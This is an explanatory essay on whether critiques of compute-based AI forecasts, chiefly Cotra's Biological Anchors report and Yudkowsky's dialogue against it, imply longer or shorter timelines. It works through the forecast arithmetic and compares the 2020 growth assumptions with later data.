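# Do critiques of compute-based AI forecasts imply longer or shorter timelines?

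## How a compute-based forecast produces a date

A compute-based forecast predicts when advanced AI will arrive by estimating how much computing power developers would need to build it and when they could afford that much. "Compute" means the number of arithmetic operations, abbreviated FLOP, that go into training or running an AI system. Most of these forecasts are about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The best-known example is Biological Anchors, a report that Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, circulated in 2020. Her median date was about 2050.

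Many critics of that date argued that advanced AI depends not only on compute but also on data, research ideas, and perhaps entirely new methods. Some concluded that transformative AI would come later than Cotra forecast, and others that it would come sooner. To see how the same argument can support both conclusions, we need to know how Cotra calculated the date.

### The compute requirement

The first half of the forecast is the compute requirement, the training compute that a transformative model would need with the methods of a stated year (2020, in Cotra's case). Nobody had trained such a model, so nobody could measure the requirement. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, treated the human brain as proof that some finite amount of compute is enough for general intelligence, and estimated that amount in six ways, each called a "biological anchor".

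Two of the anchors count operations directly. Scott Alexander goes through the multiplication in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022). A brain performs perhaps 10¹⁵ operations per second, and childhood and adolescence last about 10⁹ seconds, which gives 10²⁴ operations for a human upbringing. Cotra's median for this lifetime anchor is much higher, about 10²⁸, because she allowed for human designs being less efficient than evolved ones and largely ruled out amounts of compute that developers could already afford. The evolution anchor counts the operations of every animal that ever had neurons. Multiplying 10¹⁶ seconds by 10²⁰ animals alive at any moment and 10⁵ operations per second for each animal gives 10⁴¹ operations.

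The other four anchors start from the size of the finished model. Cotra assumed that it would run on about 10¹⁶ operations per second, ten times her central estimate for the brain, and then used this formula:

training compute = (operations per subjective second) × (subjective seconds per training example) × (number of training examples)

A subjective second is the time in which the model processes as much data as a person does in one second. The middle term, the "effective horizon length", is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. This may be about a second for predicting the next word of a text, but could be years for running a company. The number of examples grows with the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a neural network. Cotra estimated around 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters by assuming the proportions of existing networks.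 With a horizon of about nine hours (3 × 10⁴ seconds) and on the order of 10¹⁴ examples, the product of the three terms is about 3 × 10³⁴ operations.

Cotra called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty and ran the calculation for short, medium and long horizons. The medians run from 10³¹ to 10³⁸, a ten-million-fold range. The genome anchor keeps the long horizon but replaces the parameter count with 7.5 × 10⁸, the number of bytes in the human genome.

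She then gave each anchor a weight. Sorted from the cheapest to the most expensive, they look like this:

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's operations from birth to adulthood | 10²⁸ | 5% | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-sized network, examples of about half a minute | 10³¹ | 20% | 25% |
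| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes, examples of years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | 35% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain-sized network, examples of about nine hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 65% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Brain-sized network, examples of about a year | 10³⁸ | 15% | 80% |
| Evolution | All animal nervous systems in history | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 90% |
| None of these is enough | | | 10% | 100% |

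Cotra chose the weights by judgment. She kept the lifetime anchor at 5%, partly because machine learning consistently needs many more examples than humans do. For the last row, she assumed that no transformative AI would arrive this century, so her forecast cannot rise above 90% before 2100, however much chips improve or budgets grow.

The running total passes 50% in the medium-horizon row, and that row has the most influence on the median. Commentators joked about the evolution anchor, which treats the average ancestor as a nematode worm, but it has little effect on the median date. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Alexander observes that the estimates barely change if one keeps only the anchor for a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days.

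### What developers can afford

The second half of the forecast is a set of growth trends. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* (2022), a summary by a research organization that tracks AI trends, lists three:

- Spending on the largest training run. Cotra had it reaching $1 billion by 2025, up from roughly $1 million for AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system. After 2025 it doubles every two years until it hits 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, a ceiling she based on megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project.
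- The price of compute. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ operations. Cotra assumed that the price would halve every 2.5 years and level off after a millionfold fall.
- Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach the same result with less compute. She assumed that these would halve the requirement every two to three years, up to a limit that differs from anchor to anchor.

Spending times operations per dollar gives physical compute. Multiplying that by the gain from algorithmic progress gives effective compute, the central measure in Tom Davidson's 2023 successor model for Open Philanthropy. The probability for each future year is the share of the weighted distribution of requirements that lies below the effective compute a developer could buy that year.

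The result was a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra later summarized the forecast in rounder numbers in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022), as about 15% by 2036 and a median of about 2050. These are the probabilities that the necessary *compute* becomes affordable by each date. They match the probabilities of transformative AI only if developers build it about as soon as they can afford the training run, and don't find a much cheaper way to build it earlier.

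### The crossing formula

Suppose effective compute grows by the same factor every year. After *t* years it equals today's compute times the growth factor to the power *t*. Setting this equal to the requirement and taking logarithms gives the waiting time:

years = log₁₀(requirement / compute available now) / log₁₀(yearly growth factor)

The wait in years is the number of orders of magnitude still to cross divided by the number that growth covers each year. Alexander, who calls this "simple division", puts the distance in 2020 at about twelve orders of magnitude. He says that Cotra and Davidson expected a yearly growth factor of 3.6, and that later data support 10.7. At 3.6 the wait is 12 / 0.556, or about 21.6 years. At 10.7 it is 12 / 1.029, or about 11.7 years.

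The same arithmetic shows how far an error in the compute requirement moves the date. If transformative AI needs ten times more compute than the forecaster thought, the distance is thirteen orders of magnitude, and the date slips by 1.8 years at the slower growth rate and by about one year at the faster. Even a thousandfold error moves the date by only 5.4 years at the slower rate, whereas confusing the two growth rates moves it by almost ten.

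This example is simplified, because growth in Cotra's model is not constant. After 2025, her inputs combine to growth of only about 2.5 times a year (taking 2.5 years as the halving time for algorithmic progress), and the rate drops later. In a rough calculation for the medium-horizon anchor, $1 billion in 2025 buys 4 × 10²⁶ operations at 4 × 10¹⁷ per dollar, which is 7.9 orders of magnitude short of the required 3 × 10³⁴. Growth of 2.5 times a year covers 0.39 orders of magnitude annually and would close the gap in about twenty years, in 2045. But spending reaches its ceiling around 2042 and then grows only as fast as the economy, at 3% a year, which delays the date to about 2047. The full model repeats this calculation for the whole range of compute requirements and also limits algorithmic progress.

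### What a critique can change

A critic can change five things in a compute-based forecast: the compute requirement, the growth rate, the list of things needed besides compute, the list of routes that need less compute, or just the width of the distribution.

Objections to the compute requirement are the easiest to translate into years. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, reports in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021) that some technical reviewers thought the important tasks would fall at the short end of the range of horizons. Moving from the medium-horizon median to the short-horizon one lowers the requirement by 3.5 orders of magnitude, or about nine years of growth at a factor of 2.5 a year. Other objections raise the requirement. A commenter on *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post with which Cotra released her report in September 2020, points out that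 someone who thinks data is the real bottleneck can still use the model by entering a much higher requirement and letting it fall at whatever rate data collection improves.

Revisions to the growth rate often combine changes that partly offset each other, so the net result obscures the effect of each. The Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar kept Cotra's anchors but used the median growth forecasts of a group of superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. They expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, with the compute requirement halving every 1.6 years. But they also expected the most expensive training run to cost only $35 million in the mid-2020s, and spending to double only every 8.4 years after that. Together, these changes lowered the chance of affordable compute by 2050 from about 46% to about 20%. Alexander made a similar revision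 in 2022, changing the weights, the spending ceiling, economic growth, chip prices and algorithmic progress all at once, and his median moved from 2052 to about 2065.

An objection that Cotra left something out can imply longer or shorter timelines, depending on the omission. Karnofsky lists both kinds. A training run also requires researchers, experiments and a way to give the AI a huge number of attempts at the task, and these bottlenecks could cause delays even once the money is available. Timelines could be shorter if developers program some abilities directly, find methods that learn far more efficiently, or combine many specialized systems instead of paying for one enormous run. Because of such shortcuts, Epoch AI describes the date for training a single big model as a "soft upper bound" on the date of transformative AI, meaning that it will probably turn out too late. Cotra expected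 the bottlenecks to distort her near-term probabilities and the shortcuts to distort her long-term ones.

To illustrate the two effects with made-up numbers, suppose there is a 50% chance that the compute is affordable by a certain year, making that year the median.

- An added requirement: transformative AI also needs some further input, such as suitable training data, which will be ready by that year with probability 60%. Both conditions have to hold. The probability falls to 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%, and the median moves to a later year.
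- An added route: there is a separate and much cheaper method, which someone will have found and made to work by that year with probability 20%. Now transformative AI fails to arrive only if both paths fail. The probability rises to 1 − (0.5 × 0.8) = 60%, and the median moves to an earlier year.
- Both together: the expensive path works with probability 30% and the cheap one with 20%, which gives 1 − (0.7 × 0.8) = 44%.

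In the last case, the net effect is a delay only because of the probabilities chosen. If the lower-compute route had a probability of 30%, the total would be 51%, slightly above the starting point. The result also depends on whether that route needs the same scarce data. If it does, the combined probability is 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%. So a critic who says only that compute is not everything has not yet given a reason to move the date in either direction.

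The calculation assumes that the three events are independent, and they may well not be. A company rich enough to buy the chips may be rich enough to buy the data too. If the data is ready whenever the compute is, the added requirement causes no delay and the probability stays at 50%. If the two tend to exclude each other, the probability could drop as low as 10%. With only the added route, the probability stays at 50% if the cheap method appears only when the expensive one is already affordable, perhaps because discovering it takes a great deal of compute, and rises to 70% if the two never coincide. Positive correlation therefore weakens both effects. With both changes included and nothing known about correlation, the probability could be anywhere from 20% to 70%.

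However, correlation between the dates cannot reverse the direction of the effect. If every condition is necessary, transformative AI has to wait until the last one is met, so adding a condition can delay its arrival or leave it unchanged. If any one route is sufficient, transformative AI arrives by whichever is completed first, and adding another route never makes that date later.

### Uncertainty and the median

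*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* (2022) makes the remaining kind of critique, which is that the forecaster is too sure of the answer.

The objection in that comment is that Cotra used a very wide distribution for the compute requirement but single numbers for chip prices, algorithmic progress and spending, so the final result did not reflect her uncertainty about those trends.

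Widening a forecast does not by itself make it later or earlier. A bell-shaped forecast with a median of 30 years from now might give a 10% chance of arrival within 20 years and a 90% chance within 40. Doubling its width around the same median raises both the chance of arrival within 20 years and the chance of a wait longer than 40 years from 10% to about 26%. The chance of arrival within 30 years is still 50%, because widening a forecast around its median moves no probability from one side of the median to the other.

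Uncertainty about growth can change the average wait without changing the median. Suppose the distance is twelve orders of magnitude, and growth is equally likely to be 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8 orders of magnitude a year. The wait is then 30, 20 or 15 years. The median is 20 years, the same as if growth were certain to be 0.6, but the average is 21.7 because slow growth adds more years than fast growth saves.

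The 2022 comment reaches a later date than Cotra's because of a separate claim, that chip prices would keep halving only every three to four years. One reply to it argues that the added uncertainty should instead raise the chance of transformative AI by 2030, because a wider distribution has a thicker early tail as well as a thicker late one. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn allows for pandemics, wars and economic disruption, and says that these both add uncertainty and lengthen timelines. The two effects are consistent because such events mostly cause delay. They spread probability out and also shift it toward later years, and the median moves because of the shift.

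## New AI methods: Yudkowsky against Open Philanthropy

If researchers find a way to build advanced AI with much less compute, Cotra's date is too late. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who has written about AI timelines since the 1990s, thought they would find one before 2050, unless AGI (AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can) had already arrived by then. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) makes his case through invented conversations, first with earlier forecasters and then with Open Philanthropy. He revised his own claim in response to an objection he gave the Open Philanthropy character.

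### Three factors

The first conversation takes place in 1988 with the roboticist Hans Moravec. Moravec had estimated from a study of the retina that a human brain performs about 10¹³ operations per second. He extrapolated the growth of computing power to predict that supercomputers would reach that speed by about 2010, and he predicted human-level AI for the same date. The hardware arrived in 2008, but human-level AI had not been developed by 2010.

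Yudkowsky's explanation is that the date of AGI depends on three factors, and Moravec knew only one of them:

- The hardware available, which rises steadily and is easy to graph.
- The knowledge available about how to build AI. This rises too, but nobody has a good way to measure it.
- The hardware that AGI requires at each level of knowledge, about which "we know almost nothing".

As knowledge grows, the amount of hardware needed for AGI falls, and at some point it meets the rising supply. Yudkowsky thinks this is enough to predict that AGI will come eventually, but not to predict when.

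Cotra's model has a similar structure, because she also lets the compute requirement fall over time. Yudkowsky objects that she bases the starting requirement on biology, while the first AGI may use compute completely differently from a brain. He points out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast AGI for the year in which computers can draw 20 watts.

In a reply published in December 2021, Karnofsky said he *would* take a forecast based on watts seriously if AI performance improved systematically with power use, if machines were approaching the brain's consumption just as they began to master tasks like vision, and if there were no better measure. He thought compute was the better measure. This is a fair defense of counting operations, but it doesn't show that the brain's count is the right one.

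Karnofsky and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how far off Moravec's 1988 forecast of 2010 to 2020 was. Karnofsky expected transformative AI around 2060, and he thought that if this was right, Moravec had come impressively close for a technology with no roadmap. He added that the forecast would be even closer if Yudkowsky's shorter timelines were right.

### Why Yudkowsky called 2050 an overestimate

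In a conversation set in 2006, someone estimates that all the brains in evolutionary history performed about 10⁴³ operations, and concludes that AGI is a long way off. Yudkowsky says he could tell at the time that this figure was far too high, even though he didn't know which method would need less computation. Rerunning evolution is what you would do if you knew nothing about designing a mind, so almost any discovery about AI would improve on it. The improvement turned out to be deep learning, in which developers train large neural networks by gradient descent, adjusting the parameters step by step to reduce errors.

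Yudkowsky makes the same argument about Cotra's median. In her main anchors, developers train a brain-sized network by gradient descent, but thirty years is long enough for an intensively researched field to make big shifts to different kinds of methods. Researchers also have every incentive to look for the cheapest and fastest route. His example of a possible next step was mixture-of-experts, a technique for training smaller networks in pieces and combining them, although he did not expect it to lead to progress.

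The Open Philanthropy character answers that the model already includes better methods, since it halves the compute requirement every two to three years. Yudkowsky responds with two backtests. If progress in methods works like a steady discount on compute, then anyone willing to pay the old price should be able to get modern results with old methods:

- A developer without the Transformer (the network design behind the GPT models) or any other technique invented after 2017 should be able to match the language model GPT-2 with about twice its compute.
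- A developer using only the methods of 2006 should be able to reach professional level at Go with 8 to 16 times the compute of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program.

These multiples follow from the halving time. A halving every 2.5 years gives four halvings in ten years, or a factor of 16. Yudkowsky puts the implied gain from 2006 to 2021 at a factor of about 50.

Yudkowsky considers both results absurd. In 2006, researchers could not train networks with many layers, and making networks wider helped little, so they had no good use for the extra compute. The winning 2007 entry in the Netflix Prize, a machine-learning contest, averaged the outputs of 107 separate models because nobody had a standard way to get better results by putting the same effort into one big model. Yudkowsky did not run either test, but other researchers have since retrained older architectures to measure such gaps.

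If Yudkowsky is right, progress comes in jumps, and a constant halving time describes it badly. This can make a forecast wrong in either direction. After a jump, the compute requirement may be far below the trend, which makes the forecast too late. Before a jump, any affordable amount of compute may be too little, so a forecast that assumes a steady decline in the requirement will be too early. In a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten, Cotra separates incremental progress from "breakthrough" progress, which takes a transformative model from practically impossible to feasible. Her main source for the halving times measured the incremental kind.

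### The dilemma and the concession

The Open Philanthropy character then asks why Yudkowsky's argument would not have misled him in 1988. If engineers always find methods that need less compute than biology's, he should have told Moravec to expect AGI before 2010, which would have made the forecast worse. Yudkowsky gives this criticism some weight. When he was young, he hoped to beat Moravec's date and owned a T-shirt with "Singularity 2005" spray-painted on it.

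Moravec's forecast failed partly because a later paradigm used more compute. In 1988 people wrote a chess program and ran it. Deep learning added a separate training phase, which can take thousands, millions or even billions of times as much computation as running the finished system, but it saved programmers' labor and reduced how much they had to know. So a change of method does not always bring the compute required below a forecaster's estimate. We can count on it to do so only if the method in the forecast would have worked with the estimated compute, because then developers would have no reason to switch to a method that needs more. Moravec had no working method that could turn 10¹³ operations per second into intelligence, so his figure was not an upper limit on the compute required.

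If the route in Cotra's model would work with roughly the estimated compute, then her date is a soft upper bound, and new methods can only make AGI arrive sooner. If that route might fail or need far more compute, her date is not a bound, but then Yudkowsky cannot say that it is predictably too late.

He had left himself open to this objection by saying the route would probably fail. He suspected that a GPT-type network, scaled to the size of a brain and trained with 2021 techniques, would level off not far beyond GPT-3 and behave "like GPT-4 would, but not much better".

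Yudkowsky concedes that "there's some justice to that" and separates two claims. The first is that a biological estimate tells us very little about when AGI will arrive. The second, which he draws from his own model of AI progress, is that Open Philanthropy's timelines are too long. He made the same distinction four years later, in the discussion under his *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025). He wrote that neither he nor Cotra had known when AGI would arrive, but that if people insisted he name the direction of her error, her timelines were too long.

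Rejecting the biological estimate leaves us with less information, but does not by itself make AGI likely to come sooner. The claim that 2050 is too late therefore depends on Yudkowsky's own model, which he describes only loosely. He thinks knowledge mostly accumulates, that deep learning has already removed much of the need for it, and that the AI progress visible by 2020 was a sign that AGI might be close.

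Yudkowsky offers Open Philanthropy a version of his argument in its own terms. It uses a scale that runs from the compute needed to rerun evolution, about 10⁴³ operations, down to the compute needed to run a single brain. In this version, the discovery of gradient descent moved the requirement for AI about ten orders of magnitude down the scale, and later discoveries should move it further. But he calls this "nothing but a clever argument" and advises against using it to pick a year.

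Doubt about whether the modeled route will work can cancel out the effect of new methods. Suppose again that there is a 50% chance that the compute is affordable by 2050, and treat the events as independent. If the modeled route is certain to work, any chance of a cheaper one raises the total above 50%. If the modeled route has only an 80% chance of working, it contributes 40%, and there must be about a 17% chance of a cheaper route by 2050 to bring the total back to 50%. That required chance rises to 29% if the modeled route has a 60% chance of working, and to 44% if it has a 20% chance. Cotra's median already includes some of this doubt, because she kept 10% for the possibility that none of her anchors is enough.

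### Karnofsky's reply

Karnofsky argued that most of the dialogue attacks an assumption Cotra never made, namely that developers would build transformative AI by training one enormous model with the methods of 2020. Cotra estimated when they could afford to do this, reasoning that by then somebody might well have built it that way or more cheaply. On this reading, her forecast is useful for "bounding, not pinpointing" timelines, because new methods could make transformative AI affordable sooner.

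The only passage Karnofsky found that addressed this reading was Yudkowsky's guess that GPT models would level off. Karnofsky did not expect the exact GPT architecture to be enough, but he thought something not too different was a strong contender, especially with decades to improve it. Yudkowsky had called the assumption that such a system could work "probably false", but Karnofsky thought a slightly modified version of it was probably true.

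He also doubted that a new paradigm would take over by 2040. Deep learning had produced most AI breakthroughs for nearly a decade, and neural networks had been a contender throughout the field's history. Researchers may have changed paradigms more often before 2012, but he suspected this was because they were making less progress.

This is a good answer to the charge that Cotra ignored new methods, but it makes her median harder to interpret. If 2050 is a soft upper bound, the best guess should be earlier, unless something else causes delay. Yet Karnofsky's own median was later. Astral Codex Ten explained in 2022 that Cotra saw reasons to treat her estimate as an upper bound and reasons to treat it as a lower bound, and compromised by treating it as a central estimate. This may partly reflect what Karnofsky called the burden of proof. He and Cotra both tended to move their dates later because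 the claim that AI will soon transform the world needs strong evidence, and they judged informally how far to move them. Karnofsky accepted that Bio Anchors gives people with other grounds for short timelines no reason to change their minds.

### The direction depends on the year

Cotra thought the model would overstate the probability of transformative AI for a year as close as 2025, because datasets, robustness testing or regulatory compliance could hold up a project that had enough compute. She thought it would understate the probability for a year as distant as 2075, because researchers would probably have found an entirely different path by then.

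Both errors can affect the same forecast, as in this example with made-up numbers. The model gives a 10% chance by 2031. If the other inputs have a 50% chance of being ready by then, and a different path has a 2% chance of succeeding, the corrected probability is 1 − (0.95 × 0.98), or about 7%. The model gives a 50% chance by 2052. If the other inputs have a 90% chance of being ready by then, and a different path has a 20% chance of succeeding, the corrected probability is 1 − (0.55 × 0.8), or 56%. The corrections move the 10% date later and the median earlier.

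If the chance of a different path by 2052 were only 5%, the total probability by that year would be about 48%, and the median would move later. So someone can agree with both of Cotra's caveats and still not know which way to adjust her median. The direction depends on whether the alternatives start to outweigh the delays before or after 2052.

### A reader who drew the opposite conclusion

A commenter on Alexander's 2022 post found the argument about paradigm shifts convincing but thought it implied *longer* timelines than a compute calculation does. The commenter compared forecasting AI from the supply of compute to forecasting fusion power from the ability to mass-produce magnets, and was willing to call Cotra's estimate a lower bound.

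When Yudkowsky calls the date an overestimate, he treats new methods as optional ways to reach AGI sooner. The reader's analogy treats them as necessary, since a fusion plant needs magnets but cannot be built from magnets alone.

Even if AGI needs a new method, Cotra's date is not necessarily a lower bound. Suppose that deep learning can never produce AGI, and that in 2035 somebody discovers a method that can, using a small fraction of the compute in Cotra's forecast. AGI could then arrive long before 2050. Her date is a lower bound only if AGI needs both the discovery and roughly as much compute as she estimated. The fusion analogy includes this second condition without stating it, because the plant needs its magnets however good the physics becomes.

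### What humility does to a median

The last part of the dialogue is about whether a person who might be wrong should expect AGI later. A character called Humbali argues that Yudkowsky, whose timelines are shorter than Open Philanthropy's, is concentrating his probability into fewer years and is therefore more confident. Humbali says that the more Yudkowsky doubts himself, the more he should spread the probability out, which would move his median toward 2050.

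Yudkowsky answers with an extreme case. Humans have existed for at least 50,000 years without building AGI, so somebody might guess that it will take about another 50,000. This forecast is enormously spread out, but it implies roughly a 99% chance of no AGI in the next thousand years, which Humbali admits would be overconfident. A flatter distribution can therefore still imply great confidence about the near future. Humbali then falls back on a median of thirty years, the interval AI forecasters have tended to name in any decade, as the most uncertain view a reasonable person could hold. Yudkowsky sees no reason to treat it as more than one guess among many.

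A forecast can become much less certain without its median moving later, because it can widen by the same ratio in both directions. Someone with a median of ten years might think that AGI will most likely take between five and twenty years, and on reflection widen the range to between two and fifty. The median is still ten years. Humbali's argument sounds plausible because AGI cannot arrive in the past, so there seems to be room to spread out only toward later years.

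A reason to expect delay, on the other hand, can move the median later. Yudkowsky says he pushes his own timelines somewhat later because events have tended to happen more slowly than he guessed. Karnofsky's burden of proof could also move the median later if it reflects how rarely predictions of vast change come true on time. Both adjustments depend on a claim about how forecasts usually fail, which people can check against past forecasts.

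### What had happened by 2026

Nobody has trained a GPT model as large as the one Yudkowsky described in 2021. Cotra's medium-horizon anchor calls for about 3 × 10³⁴ operations. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) gives estimates of about 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, 5 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5 and more than 10²⁶ for GPT-4.5. But a plateau in performance at about GPT-4 should have appeared by now, and it has not. In February 2026 Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that the scaling laws, the regular relationships between compute and performance, had mostly held, and that AI systems were close to handling tasks that take a person a full day.

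Developers surpassed GPT-4 not only by making models larger, but also by training them with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, and having them reason at length before responding, a form of "test-time compute". Yudkowsky could therefore be right that the GPT recipe of 2021 would have stalled without additions. Karnofsky claimed that something close to that recipe could keep improving, and so far it has.

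Yudkowsky doubted that scaling would be enough for AGI, but he did not have long timelines. A commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* quotes a tweet he wrote in December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT. He guessed that scaling up ChatGPT would not be enough for AGI and that the rest would take "surprisingly long", but he also wrote that children conceived then "may have a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten. The commenter calculates that those children would start kindergarten in 2028.

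Whether a new paradigm has arrived depends on what counts as one. Alexander thinks none has, and treats the arrival of test-time compute in 2024 as a kink in the trend. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* counts it as exactly the kind of change Yudkowsky meant. Each earlier GPT generation used about a hundred times as much training compute as the one before, but GPT-5 probably used less than ten times as much as GPT-4, so a large part of the recent improvement must have come from something other than more training compute. One commenter there accepts that test-time compute provided about two years of progress almost for free, but expects its effect to be limited because long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person.

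Yudkowsky's definition in the dialogue supports Alexander on terminology, but it supports the other side on substance. He would have classed even a much-improved mixture-of-experts technique as part of deep learning, but he also said that a shift that small would invalidate Cotra's calculation if it cut costs by more than half in two years. On the figures Alexander uses, methods improved threefold a year, or ninefold in two years. Unlike a completely new paradigm, faster progress of this kind can be included in Cotra's model by changing one number.

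Another explanation for Cotra's late date appears in the discussion under *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. One defender of the compute-based approach says there that her forecast was too long mainly because it left out the help that AI would give to AI research, which Davidson later added to the model. If either explanation is right, Yudkowsky was correct that 2050 was too late, but that is not a reason to discard the whole method.

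The lack of a completely new paradigm also doesn't count against Yudkowsky's timelines. He had said that if AGI came early, developers might well build it with something like existing technology, and that new methods would matter more the longer it took. As Alexander summarizes it, either deep learning succeeds quickly or researchers have decades to replace it, and both lead to a date before 2050. He thinks the first has happened.

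A third possibility is that deep learning stalls and researchers spend decades failing to replace it. The reader who expected longer timelines would be right only if something like this happened. Yudkowsky's own guess about GPT-4 made it quite plausible in 2021, but it has become less plausible as models have improved. According to Alexander, by early 2026 most estimates for AGI fell between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and the people who still gave much later dates expected the current paradigm to fail.

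## Checking the 2020 forecast against later data

Growth rates are easier to check than the argument about new methods, which depends partly on what counts as a new method. Anyone can compare the numbers in Cotra's forecast with later data, as John Crox did in 2025 using Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. He was evaluating Davidson's 2023 successor to Cotra's model, but most of his corrections also apply to hers. In February 2026, Scott Alexander used his corrections in Astral Codex Ten to explain why Cotra's date seemed about twenty years too late.

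### What Davidson added

Davidson kept Cotra's method of estimating the compute requirement and added how AI would speed up AI research. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), he split software and hardware research into many tasks and modeled their automation. As effective compute grows, AI can do more of the tasks. Research then goes faster and investors spend more, which raises effective compute again. Open Philanthropy's report assumes that developers reach AGI by improving and scaling up current methods, without a new paradigm.

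In Alexander's figures, accounting for this feedback moved the median from 2053 to 2043. By early 2026, he thought even 2043 looked late, although AI had barely begun to speed up research. If so, leaving out that speedup cannot be the main reason AI progressed faster than Cotra expected.

### Which growth rate was wrong

Alexander's comparison breaks the growth of effective compute into four terms:

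- Spending on training. Both forecasts were close, which he finds impressive because it meant predicting the boom in data centers. GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, cost about $400 million to train on one estimate, within a factor of three of the $1 billion that Cotra expected for that year.
- The price of compute. Both were close here too. Cotra's halving time of 2.5 years means that a dollar buys 32% more operations each year, and the data Crox used show a gain of 35% to 60%.
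- The length of training runs. Neither model included it. A company that trains one model on the same chips for twice as long gets twice the compute, so longer runs added growth that both forecasts missed.
- Algorithmic progress. The forecasts had methods improving by 30% a year, and the later figure is 200%.

The first three terms multiply to give the growth of physical compute. Alexander's totals imply these yearly growth factors:

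| | Forecast | Later data | Later data ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 2.8 | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Effective compute | 3.6 | 10.7 | 3.0 |

Algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of the error, measured in orders of magnitude. In the simplified calculation with twelve orders of magnitude to cross, correcting only algorithmic progress shortens the wait from 21.6 years to 13.0. The full correction shortens it to 11.7.

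Crox's own totals are further apart, with growth of about 2.5 times a year in the original version of Davidson's model and about 12 times in Epoch AI's data. Cotra's inputs also give about 2.5 times a year after 2025, so 3.6 overstates the growth she expected in later years.

### How Cotra chose the algorithmic term

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other major part of the model. Her main source was *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), by Hernandez and Brown. They rebuilt six leading image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019 and trained each until it matched the 2012 score of the network AlexNet. The 2019 model needed about 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet. Across the six models, the compute needed for that score halved about every 16 months, which is a 1.7-fold gain in efficiency per year.

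She had two other figures to compare this with. The time commercial software took to solve a standard set of optimization problems on fixed hardware had halved about every 13 months for 21 years. A 2013 survey of six fields suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months, though she relied on a colleague's summary of it.

Cotra then lengthened the halving time to between two and three years, for two reasons that Astral Codex Ten quotes. First, large groups of researchers could work directly on a narrow benchmark, but nobody had trained a transformative model, so improvements to it would have to come indirectly from work on other systems. Second, halving the compute needed to train one might require separate advances in vision, language and motor control. She added that there was "massive room for judgment" and that some readers would prefer a shorter halving time.

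There were also reasons for a shorter one in 2020. Hernandez and Brown measured how much computation developers needed to repeat a result from 2012. By 2019 that was an easy task, and researchers had probably already found most of the large efficiency gains on it. According to Alexander, later research found that progress appears ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones. Cotra could not have used that research, but she could see from Hernandez and Brown's paper that the result was from 2012. Another reason was that she expected companies to spend a thousand times more on their largest training runs, so they would presumably also pay more people to improve the methods.

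*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues) later measured this progress directly for language models, using more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 90% confidence interval of about 2 to 22 months. Cotra's starting figure of 16 months lies inside this interval, but her final figure of two to three years lies outside it.

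Taking 2.5 years as her estimate, she had multiplied the 16-month halving time by about 1.9. Dividing by 1.9 instead would have given 8.5 months, almost exactly what Ho and colleagues later found. In the simplified calculation, the three choices lead to these waits:

- lengthening the halving time to 2.5 years: 21.6 years
- leaving it at 16 months: 18.0 years
- shortening it to 8.5 months: 13.9 years

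The direction of one adjustment therefore changed the forecast by almost eight years. Cotra's reasons for expecting slower progress were sensible, and she had no data on language models that could settle the matter, but she could have kept all three possibilities in the forecast. Someone who thought them equally likely would have given a one-in-three chance to a wait of about 14 years. As Alexander points out, Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast of early 2026.

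### How Crox reached 2030

Alexander writes that Davidson's model estimates AGI in 2030 when Crox recalculates it with Epoch AI's numbers. Those numbers account for only part of the shift to 2030. Under the model's default settings, AI can automate the whole economy by 2040. When Crox entered Epoch's faster growth rates, that date moved to late 2034.

His second change was to the compute requirement. Davidson had assumed that going from automating 1% of tasks to automating all of them would take six orders of magnitude more effective compute. Crox judged that the best systems of late 2024, which he put at about 10²⁷ operations of effective compute, could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, leaving a little over five orders of magnitude to go. This lowered the requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² operations, counted with the methods of 2022. On its own, this change moves the date to 2032.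 Together, the two changes move it to late 2028.

The year 2030 is an average of three scenarios that Crox built from these changes. Full automation arrives in 2026 in the aggressive scenario, in 2027 or 2028 in the central one, and in 2035 in the conservative one. The conservative scenario assumes that AI could automate only 1% of research tasks in 2024, that eight orders of magnitude separate this from full automation, and that growth slows sharply. In the aggressive scenario, AI can automate every task by the end of 2026, but AI could not do so in early December 2026.

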